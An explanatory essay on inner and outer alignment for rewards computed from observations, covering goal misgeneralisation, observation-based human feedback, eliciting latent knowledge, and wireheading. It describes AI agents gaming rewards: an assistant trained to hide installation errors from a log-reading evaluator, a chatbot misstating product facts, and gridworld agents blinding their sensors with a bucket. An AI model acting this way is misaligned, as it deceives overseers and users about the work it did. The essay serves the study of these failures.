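# Inner and outer alignment when reward depends on sensory observations

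## Rewards, observations and the two ways training can miss its target

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated room or a real kitchen. A training process scores its behaviour with numbers and adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Designers decide how to compute the scores, but they can rarely base them on everything they care about, because no sensor or supervisor has access to all of it. Instead, they use what a camera, a program or a person can report.

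The scores may then fail to capture what the designers want. Separately, training may produce an agent that pursues something other than the scores. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call the first problem outer alignment and the second inner alignment. The terms date from 2019. Specialists still disagree about which failures each term covers, and the disagreement is worse when the scores come from observations.

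### The loop, and what the camera leaves out

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe reinforcement learning as a loop of discrete steps. At each step the agent receives the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. With s for state, a for action and r for reward, the sequence is s₀, a₀, r₁, s₁, a₁, r₂, and so on. One of their examples is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. Its reward is usually 0, but it gets 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The total reward over a run is the return, and training aims for a high average return, which can mean passing up a can now to recharge.

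An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it receives into actions, and is now usually a neural network. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. The can robot gets no reward for entering a room full of empty cans, but that situation has a high value because reward for collecting them will soon follow. When more reward follows than the value function predicted, training raises the estimates for the situations that led to the reward and makes the actions that led to it more likely.

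Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when the hardware that does it is inside a robot's body, because this computation defines the task and so "must be beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily". They also treat the sensors as part of the environment. This is a convention for setting up problems, and it doesn't physically prevent a robot with an arm from reaching its own camera.

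In their basic loop, the agent also receives the state itself, whereas a real robot receives a camera image. The robot's situation is called partial observability. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) write it as o = O(s), where s is the full state of the environment, o is the observation, and O is the function that maps states to observations. Several states can produce the same observation. For example, a cupboard with its door shut looks the same whether or not there is a mouse inside.

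Lang and colleagues study a case in which the policy has access to the whole state while the human evaluator gets only observations. The evaluator has to form a belief about what lay behind the observations and base its grade on that belief. They mention an earlier experiment in which evaluators misread the movements of a simulated robot hand. A limited view makes a task harder for an agent to perform, but when the evaluator's view is limited, it restricts what the reward can specify. An observation-based reward has the form r = R(O(s)), so two states with the same observation earn the same reward, even if the designers prefer one to the other.

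### An apricot on a plate

*Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital's online reference work on alignment, gives a simple example in which designers want a robot to put one apricot on a plate. In the original, a person watches and presses a reward button when they see an apricot there. Suppose instead that a program inspects a camera image and gives a reward of 1 if the image shows an apricot on the plate and 0 if it doesn't.

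The designers want the state to include an apricot on the plate, but the reward measures a feature of the observation. The trained robot's goal is a property of the robot. Nobody wrote that goal down, so we have to infer it from the robot's choices.

The designers' goal and the reward coincide as long as every apricot picture comes from an apricot, and Arbital grants that the arrangement works in that case. The entry then lists ways the robot could break this match. It could fool the observer with fakes that are easy to make, which is enough to show the problem. It could also seize the reward button, alter the link between the button and the signal, or take over the signal channel.

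The same training could produce three equally skilled robots with different goals. The first aims for apricots on the plate, the second for camera images of apricots on the plate, and the third for any small orange object on the plate.

| Situation | Designers satisfied? | Reward | Apricot robot's goal achieved? | Image robot's goal achieved? | Orange-object robot's goal achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
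| Apricot on plate, clear view | yes | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Empty plate | no | 0 | no | no | no |
| Wax apricot on plate | no | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Tangerine on plate | no | 0 | no | no | yes |
| Apricot on plate, lens covered | yes | 0 | yes | no | yes |

If the training kitchen only contains the situations in the first two rows, all three robots behave identically and earn the same rewards. Their behavior differs in the other rows. Across the whole table, the image robot's column matches the reward, the apricot robot's column matches what the designers want, and the orange-object robot's column fully matches neither.

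### Outer and inner alignment

The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" come from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return.

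Sometimes the network that training finds is itself an optimiser, which evaluates plans against its own criterion. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a network a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* as the opposite of *meta*) and its criterion the mesa-objective. It defines the inner alignment problem as eliminating the gap between the base objective, which is the one used in training, and the mesa-objective, and the outer alignment problem as eliminating the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended.

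Why should an inner gap open at all? On the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimiser finds the best policy for its own objective, they write the relationship as

```
θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ],   where   π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]
```

Here θ stands for the network's settings and π_θ for the policy they produce. Training picks θ by how well the policy scores on O_base. The mesa-objective O_mesa affects that choice only through the behaviour it leads to, so training can select any mesa-objective that produces high-scoring behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze in which every door is red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, which in that maze is equivalent to a reward of 1 for reaching something red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to the doors or to the red objects. Redness here is a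 proxy, a feature that correlates with reward in training but may not elsewhere. They call an agent pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not robustly beyond it.

Sutton and Barto write that "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." This roughly describes what training selects for, but the maze example gives reason to doubt that the resulting agent aims to maximize reward.

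Under these definitions, the image robot in the table is perfectly inner aligned, and its only problem is outer misalignment. The orange-object robot has both problems. Somewhat oddly, the apricot robot, the only one the designers would be glad to have, also counts as inner misaligned, because its goal departs from the reward when the fruit is wax or the lens cap is on. Its inner misalignment happens to cancel the outer misalignment. Agreement with an observation-based reward is therefore a dubious aim in itself.

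Strictly, this notion of inner alignment applies only to networks that search internally, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid the problem by preventing such networks from arising. In a looser usage, any trained agent is inner aligned if what it pursues agrees with the reward it was trained on.

Steven Byrnes distinguishes outer from inner alignment differently in *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026). Byrnes writes about a hypothetical future AI whose learning resembles the brain's. Its programmers write a reward function, and the agent learns a value function that judges the plans it thinks up. Outer alignment means that the reward function gives rewards that agree with what the designers want. Inner alignment means that the value function's rating of a plan agrees with the reward the plan would eventually bring. Because the agent is designed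 to plan, these definitions don't depend on whether training happens to produce an internal search.

Byrnes warns readers that "inner alignment" is used in two ways. In the 2019 paper, training resembles evolution, an outer search that produces a whole goal-seeking creature. In Byrnes's usage, it resembles a single lifetime, in which a brain learns from fixed innate drives what to expect from its plans. Byrnes thinks the usages have a lot in common, which seems fair, but they differ on whether simple agents have an inner alignment problem. A network that does no internal search has none in the 2019 sense, while in Byrnes's sense an agent with a learned value function has one from the start of training, when the value function is still random.

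In *What is inner alignment?*, Jan Leike compares the reward function that a policy implicitly represents with the desired one, in new tasks where the policy receives no reward. By this test, the apricot robot would pass if "desired" means what the designers want.

None of these definitions requires anyone to perfect a reward and then make the agent care about nothing else. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises an essay in which Alex Turner argues against that strategy.

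### Competence in the service of the wrong goal

A situation is out of distribution if it is unlike those the agent met in training. The blue doors are out of distribution for the maze agent, and so is wax fruit for a robot that has only handled real fruit. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), distinguish two ways an agent can fail in such situations. In capability misgeneralisation, the agent becomes incompetent, as when the robot's arm knocks over the plate. In goal misgeneralisation, it competently advances an unintended goal, as when the arm places a wax apricot in the exact centre of the plate.

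The difference affects which repairs work. An agent may plan with one model of how the world responds to its actions and another of what earns reward. Improving the world model will usually fix clumsy behaviour. But Ngo, Chan and Mindermann point out that if the reward model is biased, the same improvement can make matters worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

Langosco and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), define the failure for reinforcement learning as an agent keeping its capabilities out of distribution but pursuing the wrong goal. For example, the agent may still dodge obstacles skilfully but navigate to the wrong place. *CoinRun* (2023), named after a platform game, describes the failure using a second reward function. The agent behaves as if it were maximising that function in both training and the test,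 but doing so maximises the true reward only in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) widens the definition to any kind of machine learning and adds the requirement that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, while its behaviour fits some other goal. This requirement is useful for designing tests. If the new kitchen contains only wax fruit, we learn little from seeing the robot serve it. A fair test also puts a real apricot within easy reach.

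### One robot, two diagnoses

Suppose every apricot in the training kitchen was real, so every reward went to a real success, but the robot learned to pursue apricot images. In a new kitchen with a bowl of decorative fruit, it serves a wax one. Is this a failure of outer or inner alignment?

Under the 2019 definitions, the failure is outer. The reward function would have rewarded wax too, so it never matched the designers' intention, and the robot's goal matches the function completely. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* instead sorts failures by their main cause: incorrect rewards during training, or the way the policy generalises from the rewards it got. No reward in this kitchen was incorrect, so by that standard the failure is inner, and also a clear case of goal misgeneralisation.

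Suppose a few wax apricots had got into the training kitchen and earned a reward of 1 like the other apricots. The reward function is the same as before, and we can assume that the robot and what it later does with the decorative fruit are too. Yet if we classify the failure by its cause, the diagnosis starts to shift from inner misalignment towards outer misalignment, and it's hard to say how many wax apricots it would take to complete the shift.

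Alignment researchers have trouble with the distinction between outer and inner misalignment in practice. In *Pop quiz*, Rohin Shah reports showing two failure scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. A majority judged the first to be outer misalignment and almost everyone judged the second to be inner, even though the second was the first with more information added. Shah concludes that classifying failures this way is misguided. The survey was small and informal, but the inconsistency it found doesn't depend on the size of the group.

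Watching the robot during training won't settle the question either. Hubinger and colleagues describe an environment in which the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp lights ten seconds later. The reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants lamplight will both press as often as they can. The timing offers a clue, since the reward arrives with the light rather than the press, but training selects on behaviour, and both agents behave the same way. The problem is worse for the apricot robot because its reward is computed from the image, so a clue of that kind would point to the image rather than the fruit.

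Byrnes argues that many different value functions fit any given history of rewards, and that they assign different values to plans the agent has never tried. For example, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying may produce the same history. A value function that assigns high value to receiving reward itself always fits the history.

That candidate leads Byrnes to a dilemma. A value function that predicted reward perfectly would rate a plan to hack the reward mechanism highly, but one that predicted reward inaccurately would be inner misaligned by definition. Wax apricots raise a milder form of the same problem, since learning that wax apricots earn reward makes the robot's value function more accurate and the robot less useful. Byrnes still considers the outer/inner split an excellent starting point, but proposes stepping outside it here and judging each update to the value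 function by whether it brings the agent closer to what the designer intended. This looks like the right standard for rewards computed from observations, but it is hard to apply because the training process has access only to r, not to the designer's intention.

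## What a reward computed from observations cannot tell apart

Suppose the designers of the apricot robot replace their image-checking program with an ideal human judge. This wise and decent person studies each camera image for as long as necessary and then gives it a score, which becomes the robot's reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner imagines such a judge in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019) and argues that the reward may still fail to produce the behaviour we want.

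### Grading one picture at a time

The judge can give a completely black image only one score, though the lens cap may be on, it may be night, or the roof may have fallen in. Likewise, an image of people dying is terrible if the people are real and harmless if somebody made it in Photoshop. More reflection won't help, because the image doesn't contain the facts that distinguish these cases.

As a compromise, the designers could score each image by how good the world usually is when the camera shows it, but that depends on what the robot does. Rewarding apricot images may change the robot's behavior, and with it how often those images come from real apricots. The designers therefore have to work out which images the robot could bring about, by what means, and how the scores would influence its choice among them.

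Turner's example is a reward that grows with the number of blue pixels in the camera image. An agent that can show itself a solid blue image forever gets more reward by doing that than by looking at blue objects. If the environment offers no such option, the same reward does favour looking at blue objects. A newsletter summary posted under the essay gives a more everyday example, in which designers want an agent to gather all the blue blocks in a room and reward it for having blue in view. This might work very well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but it fails if the agent also has a brush and blue paint.

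Turner concludes that whether a reward function is aligned depends on the environment, so nobody can establish alignment by inspecting the reward function alone. Turner assumes partial observability, a reward that depends only on the current observation, and a far-sighted agent that plans well enough to find the behaviour with the highest return. Turner thinks a reward computed from the last several observations together has the same problem, unless the number of observations is absurdly large.

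The problem goes away if the environment is fully observable. Turner cites a theorem that, in an environment with finitely many states and no randomness, some reward on single states makes desirable behaviour the only optimal behaviour. A very rich stream of observations probably reduces the problem too. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that grade whole recordings of behaviour, because two runs that end in the same image may differ earlier.

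Turner argues in the essay, without proving it, that a good reward of this type might not exist, which is worse than its being hard to find. In the comments, Turner makes a firmer claim about one special case, that giving a perfect planner any reward that is a linear function of the camera's colour values, other than zero everywhere, ends in disaster.

One commenter suggested that designers compute the reward from states in the agent's internal model of the world, which might represent what lies behind a black image. Turner asked whether this could produce an agent that maximises the number of diamonds in the world. Someone would still have to identify the part of the model that represents diamonds, precisely enough that the agent's best plan involves real ones. The commenter agreed that this was the hard part but drew some hope from research on image classifiers that resist trick inputs.

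Turner has since disowned the essay's premise that reward functions specify goals. This affects predictions about which goals a trained agent will pursue, but not which behaviour would collect more reward. We can work that out by hand in a small enough kitchen example.

### Three steps to the fruit, one to the photograph

Fetching a real apricot from the fridge and putting it on the plate takes the robot three steps. A drawer next to the robot holds a good photograph of an apricot on a plate, and holding it in front of the camera takes one step. Both produce exactly the same image. The run ends when that image appears, and every other image earns 0. Later rewards count for less, as is usual in reinforcement learning: each step multiplies a reward by a discount factor, here 0.9. If the apricot image earns 1, the returns are

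```
real apricot:   0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.729
photograph:     0.9 × 1             = 0.9
```

Raising the reward doesn't help. If the image earns 10, the return is 7.29 for the fruit and 9 for the photograph. If it earns a negative reward, the robot does best to avoid both, and if it earns 0, the robot has no reason to do anything. So with discounting, the robot prefers the photograph whenever the image earns a positive reward. A discount factor of 0.99 only narrows the gap, with returns of 0.970 for the fruit and 0.990 for the photograph when the reward is 1. Without discounting, the two options tie.

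Changing the kitchen helps. If the photograph is in a cellar five steps away, it is worth only 0.59, and the optimal robot fetches the fruit. The reward function is the same as before, but someone who tested it only in this second kitchen would find nothing wrong with it.

The designers could reward something the robot sees on the way to the fruit. Suppose the first step gives a view into the open fridge, and they attach a reward of x to that view. The trip is now worth 0.9x + 0.729, which beats the photograph if x is more than 0.19. But if the robot can stand at the fridge and collect x at every step, another step of staring earns more than the delay loses whenever x is more than 0.09. Any x large enough to make the trip beat the photograph therefore makes the robot stare into the fridge forever. A door that swings shut after one step would prevent this, but the design would then again depend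 on a fact about the kitchen.

A judge who watches the whole recording can more easily tell the two runs apart, as long as the recordings look different. One shows a fridge, a gripper and a piece of fruit, and the other shows a drawer and a photograph, so the judge can give the first run a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0.

### When the evaluator sees only the log

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, a human evaluator compares two whole runs and says which is better. A program fits a return function to many such choices, and training looks for the policy that scores highest on that function. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluator saw everything that happened. Lang and colleagues drop this assumption because AI assistants increasingly work in the background with web pages and software tools, and checking all of that work takes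 too long.

Write s⃗ for the sequence of states in a run and G(s⃗) for its true return. In the usual model, the evaluator prefers run s⃗ to run s⃗′ with probability

```
σ( β · [ G(s⃗) − G(s⃗′) ] ),   where   σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

The function σ turns a difference in return into a probability, and β measures how reliably the evaluator picks the better run. If the evaluator has a full view and makes enough comparisons, its choices reveal the difference in return between any two runs. This determines G up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

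Now suppose that the evaluator gets only a sequence of observations, o⃗. Lang and colleagues give the evaluator a belief B(s⃗ | o⃗), the probability that s⃗ is what really happened. The evaluator then judges by the expected return

```
(B·G)(o⃗) = Σ B(s⃗ | o⃗) · G(s⃗),   summed over all s⃗
```

A learning program that ignores the guesswork treats this number as the return of the actual run, so it learns G_obs(s⃗), how good the run looks. J(π) is the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) is its average apparent return. If comparisons are unlimited and the state fully determines the observations, training selects the policy with the highest J_obs.

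The evaluators in this model never get tired or contradict themselves, and Lang and colleagues expect real feedback to cause problems at least as bad. In one respect, though, the model underestimates what evaluators could do, because it keeps their beliefs fixed while the policy changes. With an ideal reasoner who knew the exact policy, J_obs would equal J, even if the reasoner saw nothing.

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or 0 if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or 0. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one:

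- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J, so it gives up real value to make a good impression.

They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has an hour a week to talk to an advisor. Fifteen minutes would be enough to cover last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it. The advisor ends up very well informed, but the two of them never discuss what to do next.

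Lang and colleagues prove that if training selects a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest J_obs, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the best one. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the selected policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality: a worse policy can score highest only if evaluation error raises its score, relative to the better policy's, by at least as much as its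 true return falls short.

"Deceptive" is a strong word for this, because the definition requires false beliefs that help the policy's score but doesn't require any intention to create them. A very simple program could meet that definition.

In one worked example, an AI assistant installs the driver for a graphics chip. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the chip for general computing. It can try this in the ordinary way or with a command that suppresses error messages. The evaluator sees only the log. Stopping has a return of 1, a successful installation 11, and a visible failure −4. A hidden failure has a return of −4 − r, where r is how much the user minds the concealment.

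Stopping and failing silently leave the same log, which mentions the driver and nothing else. Let p_H be the probability that an evaluator with this log in hand gives to a hidden failure. The log then looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r), and this is better than a visible failure whenever

```
p_H < 5 / (5 + r)
```

If r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator who thinks there is an 80% chance that the quiet log hides a failure would still rate the assistant higher for hiding a failure than for admitting it.

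The table compares the three policies for r = 1 in two situations. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a quiet log means a hidden failure. In the second, installation succeeds 10% of the time, and the evaluator puts that chance at 90%.

| After installing the driver | True return, 50% success | Apparent return, 50% success | True return, 10% success | Apparent return, 10% success |
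|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When the odds of success are even, the best policy is to attempt the task and show any errors, but training selects deceptive inflation, where the assistant hides them. When the odds are poor, the assistant should stop. Because stopping looks suspicious, training instead selects an attempt that will probably fail, with any errors left visible, which is called overjustification.

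If real evaluators caught on and became more suspicious, that would solve the problem in the first situation once p_H passed 5/6, but no level of suspicion would solve it in the second. Stopping there always leaves the quiet log, while an attempt with hidden errors leaves the same log when it fails and an impressive one when it succeeds. Hiding errors therefore always looks better than stopping, even though stopping is the right thing to do.

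An evaluator's trust can also lead to the wrong behavior. In a companion example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work, whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. A more verbose setting prints proof of success, but the user finds the extra text annoying. Suppose installation has a 50% chance of success and the extra text carries a small penalty. An evaluator who thinks a quiet log has more than a 30% chance of meaning success trains the assistant to skip NumPy, while a less trusting evaluator trains it to use the verbose setting. Neither trains it to use the plain installation that the user wants.

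Lang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The switches between policies occurred where the algebra predicted in every case for CUDA and in all but four cases for NumPy. The environments have only a handful of states, so the experiments confirm the calculations but do not show how often language models get into such situations.

### Working back from what the evaluator believed

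Part of the problem is that the learning program treats the evaluator's guesses as knowledge. If the program were given the evaluator's beliefs, it could sometimes work out which true returns would lead someone with those beliefs to make the same choices.

Suppose an evaluator sees an image of an apricot and thinks the fruit is 80% likely to be real and 20% likely to be wax. If a real apricot is worth 1 and a wax one 0, the image has an expected value of 0.8. If a real apricot is worth 0.75 and a wax one 1, the expected value is still 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. If the evaluator never gets a view that distinguishes real fruit from wax, both sets of values lead to the same choices, even though the second assigns a higher value to wax.

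Lang and colleagues' theorem describes all such alternatives. A return function G̃ fits every choice the evaluator could make exactly when

```
G̃ = G + G′ + c,   with   G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ
```

Here c is a constant, and Γ adds up the rewards of the states in a run to give its return. The image of Γ, im Γ, contains every return function that some reward on states could produce. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees. The ambiguity is the set of changes that belong to both. If the only such change is zero, the choices determine the true return up to a constant. Otherwise, no amount of feedback can do so.

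In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The learning program can therefore add a huge reward to success with errors suppressed, subtract a matching amount from ordinary success, and still fit all the evaluator's choices. This ambiguity is dangerous because a policy trained on that return function hides errors. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the evaluator also confuses two runs. The program can learn the value of stopping from runs that the evaluator sees clearly, then use it and the evaluator's known beliefs to calculate the value of a silent success.

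In four simulated tests, the ordinary method never found the best policy, while a program that knew the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. The fourth was a CUDA case with leftover ambiguity. The program did find the best policy in another CUDA case with the same ambiguity, which Lang and colleagues attribute to luck. They also show that when there is no ambiguity, a small mistake about the beliefs causes only a small mistake in the return. When there is ambiguity, knowing the beliefs can make the result worse. In one of their constructed cases, a return function that fits the feedback leads to a policy even worse than the one with the highest J_obs.

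In practice, nobody can write down an evaluator's probability for every possible sequence of states, and no evaluator has such probabilities anyway. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security hole. For each observation, the evaluator has a belief about how strongly each feature is present, and attaches some value to each feature. Feedback then determines the true return if scaling and adding the believed feature combinations from all observations can produce every combination that can really occur.

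In one example, an evaluator grades four blocks of code and misses a security hole in one of them, grading it as clean. The grades then contain no information about how bad security holes are, so a return function that rewards holes fits them perfectly. The problem disappears if the evaluator also grades a fifth block and spots the hole in it. The evaluator still misjudges the earlier block, but a program with information about the mistake can interpret that grade correctly. The same reasoning applies to the simulated robot hand. Evaluators thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their praise was good evidence about how good grasping is, provided somebody knew what they believed.

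Knowing what the human evaluators believed is still the difficult part. Lang and Forré show that an approximate belief model is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large pretrained models, which is reasonable, but they don't test it experimentally.

Human feedback can also depend on how skilled people believe the agent is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, one faster and one more cautious. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, and others had watched it crash. In the final groups of 46, those who had seen the crashes leaned more towards the cautious clips (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis kept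 only answers given with very high confidence, and neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video beforehand. Still, all the clips showed legal driving, and participants seem to have based their choices partly on what they expected such a car to do next.

Those expectations affect training. Dandekar and colleagues trained agents in a grid world with cliffs, using the preferences of simulated labellers. When half of the agent's moves were random, agents trained with labellers who assumed flawless control earned an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for agents trained with labellers who knew about the noise. The labellers who assumed flawless control had recommended paths along the cliff edge. With 10% noise, however, their preferences led to better returns than those of labellers who knew about the noise.

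An evaluator can also have a complete record and still misjudge what will follow from it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the customer and giving the ratings. When the ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the available TVs had that resolution, though none did. When the rater instead saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, real value rose along with satisfaction, and this method also did better in a study with human users. The simulation can be imperfect, as long as the chatbot's sales talk can't influence it.

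Work from 2026 moves away from detailed models of what evaluators believe. Li and colleagues argue that handwritten belief models don't carry over to open-ended tasks. They train a second system to read the agent's full record and point out deception, and a verifier checks its accusations before the agent loses any reward. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), the agent looks for signs that its human teacher is mistaken about what the agent knows, and then tells the teacher. Both approaches are meant to improve the evaluator's information before grading. This seems more promising than correcting the grade afterwards, because when two different situations have led to exactly the same feedback, there may be no information left to correct it with.

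### Facts that nobody can check

More information helps only if someone can get it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the general problem "inaccessible information." He informally defines a fact as accessible if we can check it ourselves, or if a model trained on facts we can check would also report it correctly. For example, what Alice will say next is accessible because we can wait and listen, but what she is thinking is inaccessible, at least for now.

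A model that predicts Alice's words well may have a detailed representation of her thoughts. If we train it to describe those thoughts, we can reward answers that are plausible and consistent, but we have no correct answers to compare them with. One policy that does well in this training translates the model's representation of Alice into words. Another predicts which answer the trainers will score highest and gives that answer. Once the model can predict the trainers well enough, the second policy scores at least as well as the first. It may also be simpler to learn, because it doesn't need to translate thoughts into words. Because the trainers have to be able to compute the reward, it can't favour the truthful policy on questions where they don't know the truth.

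The photograph of the apricot and the suppressed error message are small cases of this, in which the designers care about a fact that the reward doesn't reflect. A better camera or a fuller log would fix them, though sensor tampering would bring the problem back. Christiano is concerned with facts that no available instrument records, such as whether a plan would leave people in a good position in the long run. Christiano compares this to a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure, including the goodwill of its customers and the quality of its code.

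Christiano expects this to become dangerous if AI systems can use such information to pursue easily measured goals while people can't use it to pursue what they care about. The systems with measurable goals would then have better plans. The danger also depends on assumptions about who builds such systems and how fiercely they compete, which Christiano treats as separate questions.

Getting a model to report what it knows in these cases is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and one part of Christiano's worry has now been proved. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI weather reporter that answers questions from a station's readings of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers can mark answers about the readings but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. When asked about sunshine after training, the reporter may honestly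 give its own best guess, or it may give the answer that its developers would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based on feedback about behaviour alone is certain to produce the honest reporter, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how likely the other reporter is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

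## Agents that can change what their sensors report

The robot with the photograph depended on somebody having left a suitable picture in the drawer. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered agents with a more general tool, which they called the delusion box. It replaces whatever the sensors report with whatever the agent chooses. They argued that several kinds of capable agent would use it.

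### The delusion box

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes the delusion box as a function d that maps observations to observations. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and d. The environment sends an observation o, and the agent receives d(o). The agent can choose a d that leaves observations unchanged or one that turns every observation into the one with the highest reward.

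Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the agent isn't certain that the box exists. P is its credence that it does, and r is the average reward it expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare a lower limit on the value of trying the box with an upper limit on the value of leaving it alone:

```
trying the box:      value ≥ P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P
leaving it alone:    value ≤ P × r + (1 − P) × 1
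```

The first line assumes that the agent gets nothing if it reaches for a box that isn't there. The second assumes that in a world without the box, ordinary work would have earned full reward. Even on these assumptions the agent is sure to prefer the box when P > rP + 1 − P, which rearranges to

```
P > 1 / (2 − r)
```

With r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An agent that already earns 0.9 needs a credence of about 0.91. Below the threshold, the agent may still use the box, because both limits are chosen to disfavor using it. If the box exists, exploring can bring P as close to 1 as the agent likes, so any agent with r below 1 can eventually exceed the threshold. Hibbard notes that these arguments look formal but aren't complete proofs.

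Ring and Orseau also conclude that an agent would use the delusion box, which lets it change its own observations, if its goal is a function of those observations or if it tries to predict the next one. Prediction is easy when the box keeps the observation constant. But an agent that seeks out observations it considers improbable won't use the box consistently.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a runnable example. An agent moves around a small grid and waters tomato plants by walking over them. At each step, every tomato has a 3% chance of drying out, so the agent has to keep watering. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell holds a bucket, and when the agent puts it over its head, it sees every tomato as watered, although this doesn't water any of them. A separate performance score, which the agent never receives, counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

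After a million training steps on this task, two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, had both learned to use the bucket instead of watering. They earned high reward but performed poorly. These results come from 20 random seeds, excluding the worst-performing quarter of runs.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* questions whether its own test is fair, asking how the agent is supposed to know that the bucket isn't an ingenious sprinkler. The agent can't learn this from the reward, since both would produce the same observations. The experiment also let the agents find the bucket by chance during training and collect reward for using it. It therefore shows what training selects when tampering is easy, but not whether trained agents want reward as such. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the task in a set of gridworlds for agents built on language models.

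### Two places to tamper

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, locate the tampering between the judge and the agent. A judge with the true utility function u\* looks at the state s and issues an inner reward ř. The agent receives only r:

```
ř = u*(s)        r = d_s(ř)
```

Here d_s is the self-delusion function. It is part of the state, so the agent's actions can change it. Normally it returns ř unchanged. If a chess-playing agent rewires its reward sensor to show 1 permanently, d_s becomes the function that returns 1 for every input, and losing a game no longer lowers the reward the agent observes. This is usually called wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected to eat because they could stimulate their own pleasure centres through a wire.

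The judge in this picture sees the true state. When a program instead computes the reward from a camera image, the agent can interfere with the image as well as the program. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. The apricot robot tampers with the reward function if it edits the image-checking program, or if it corrupts the human feedback used to train such a program. If it holds up a photograph to the camera, it tampers with the input, because the program is unchanged but the image no longer carries the intended information.

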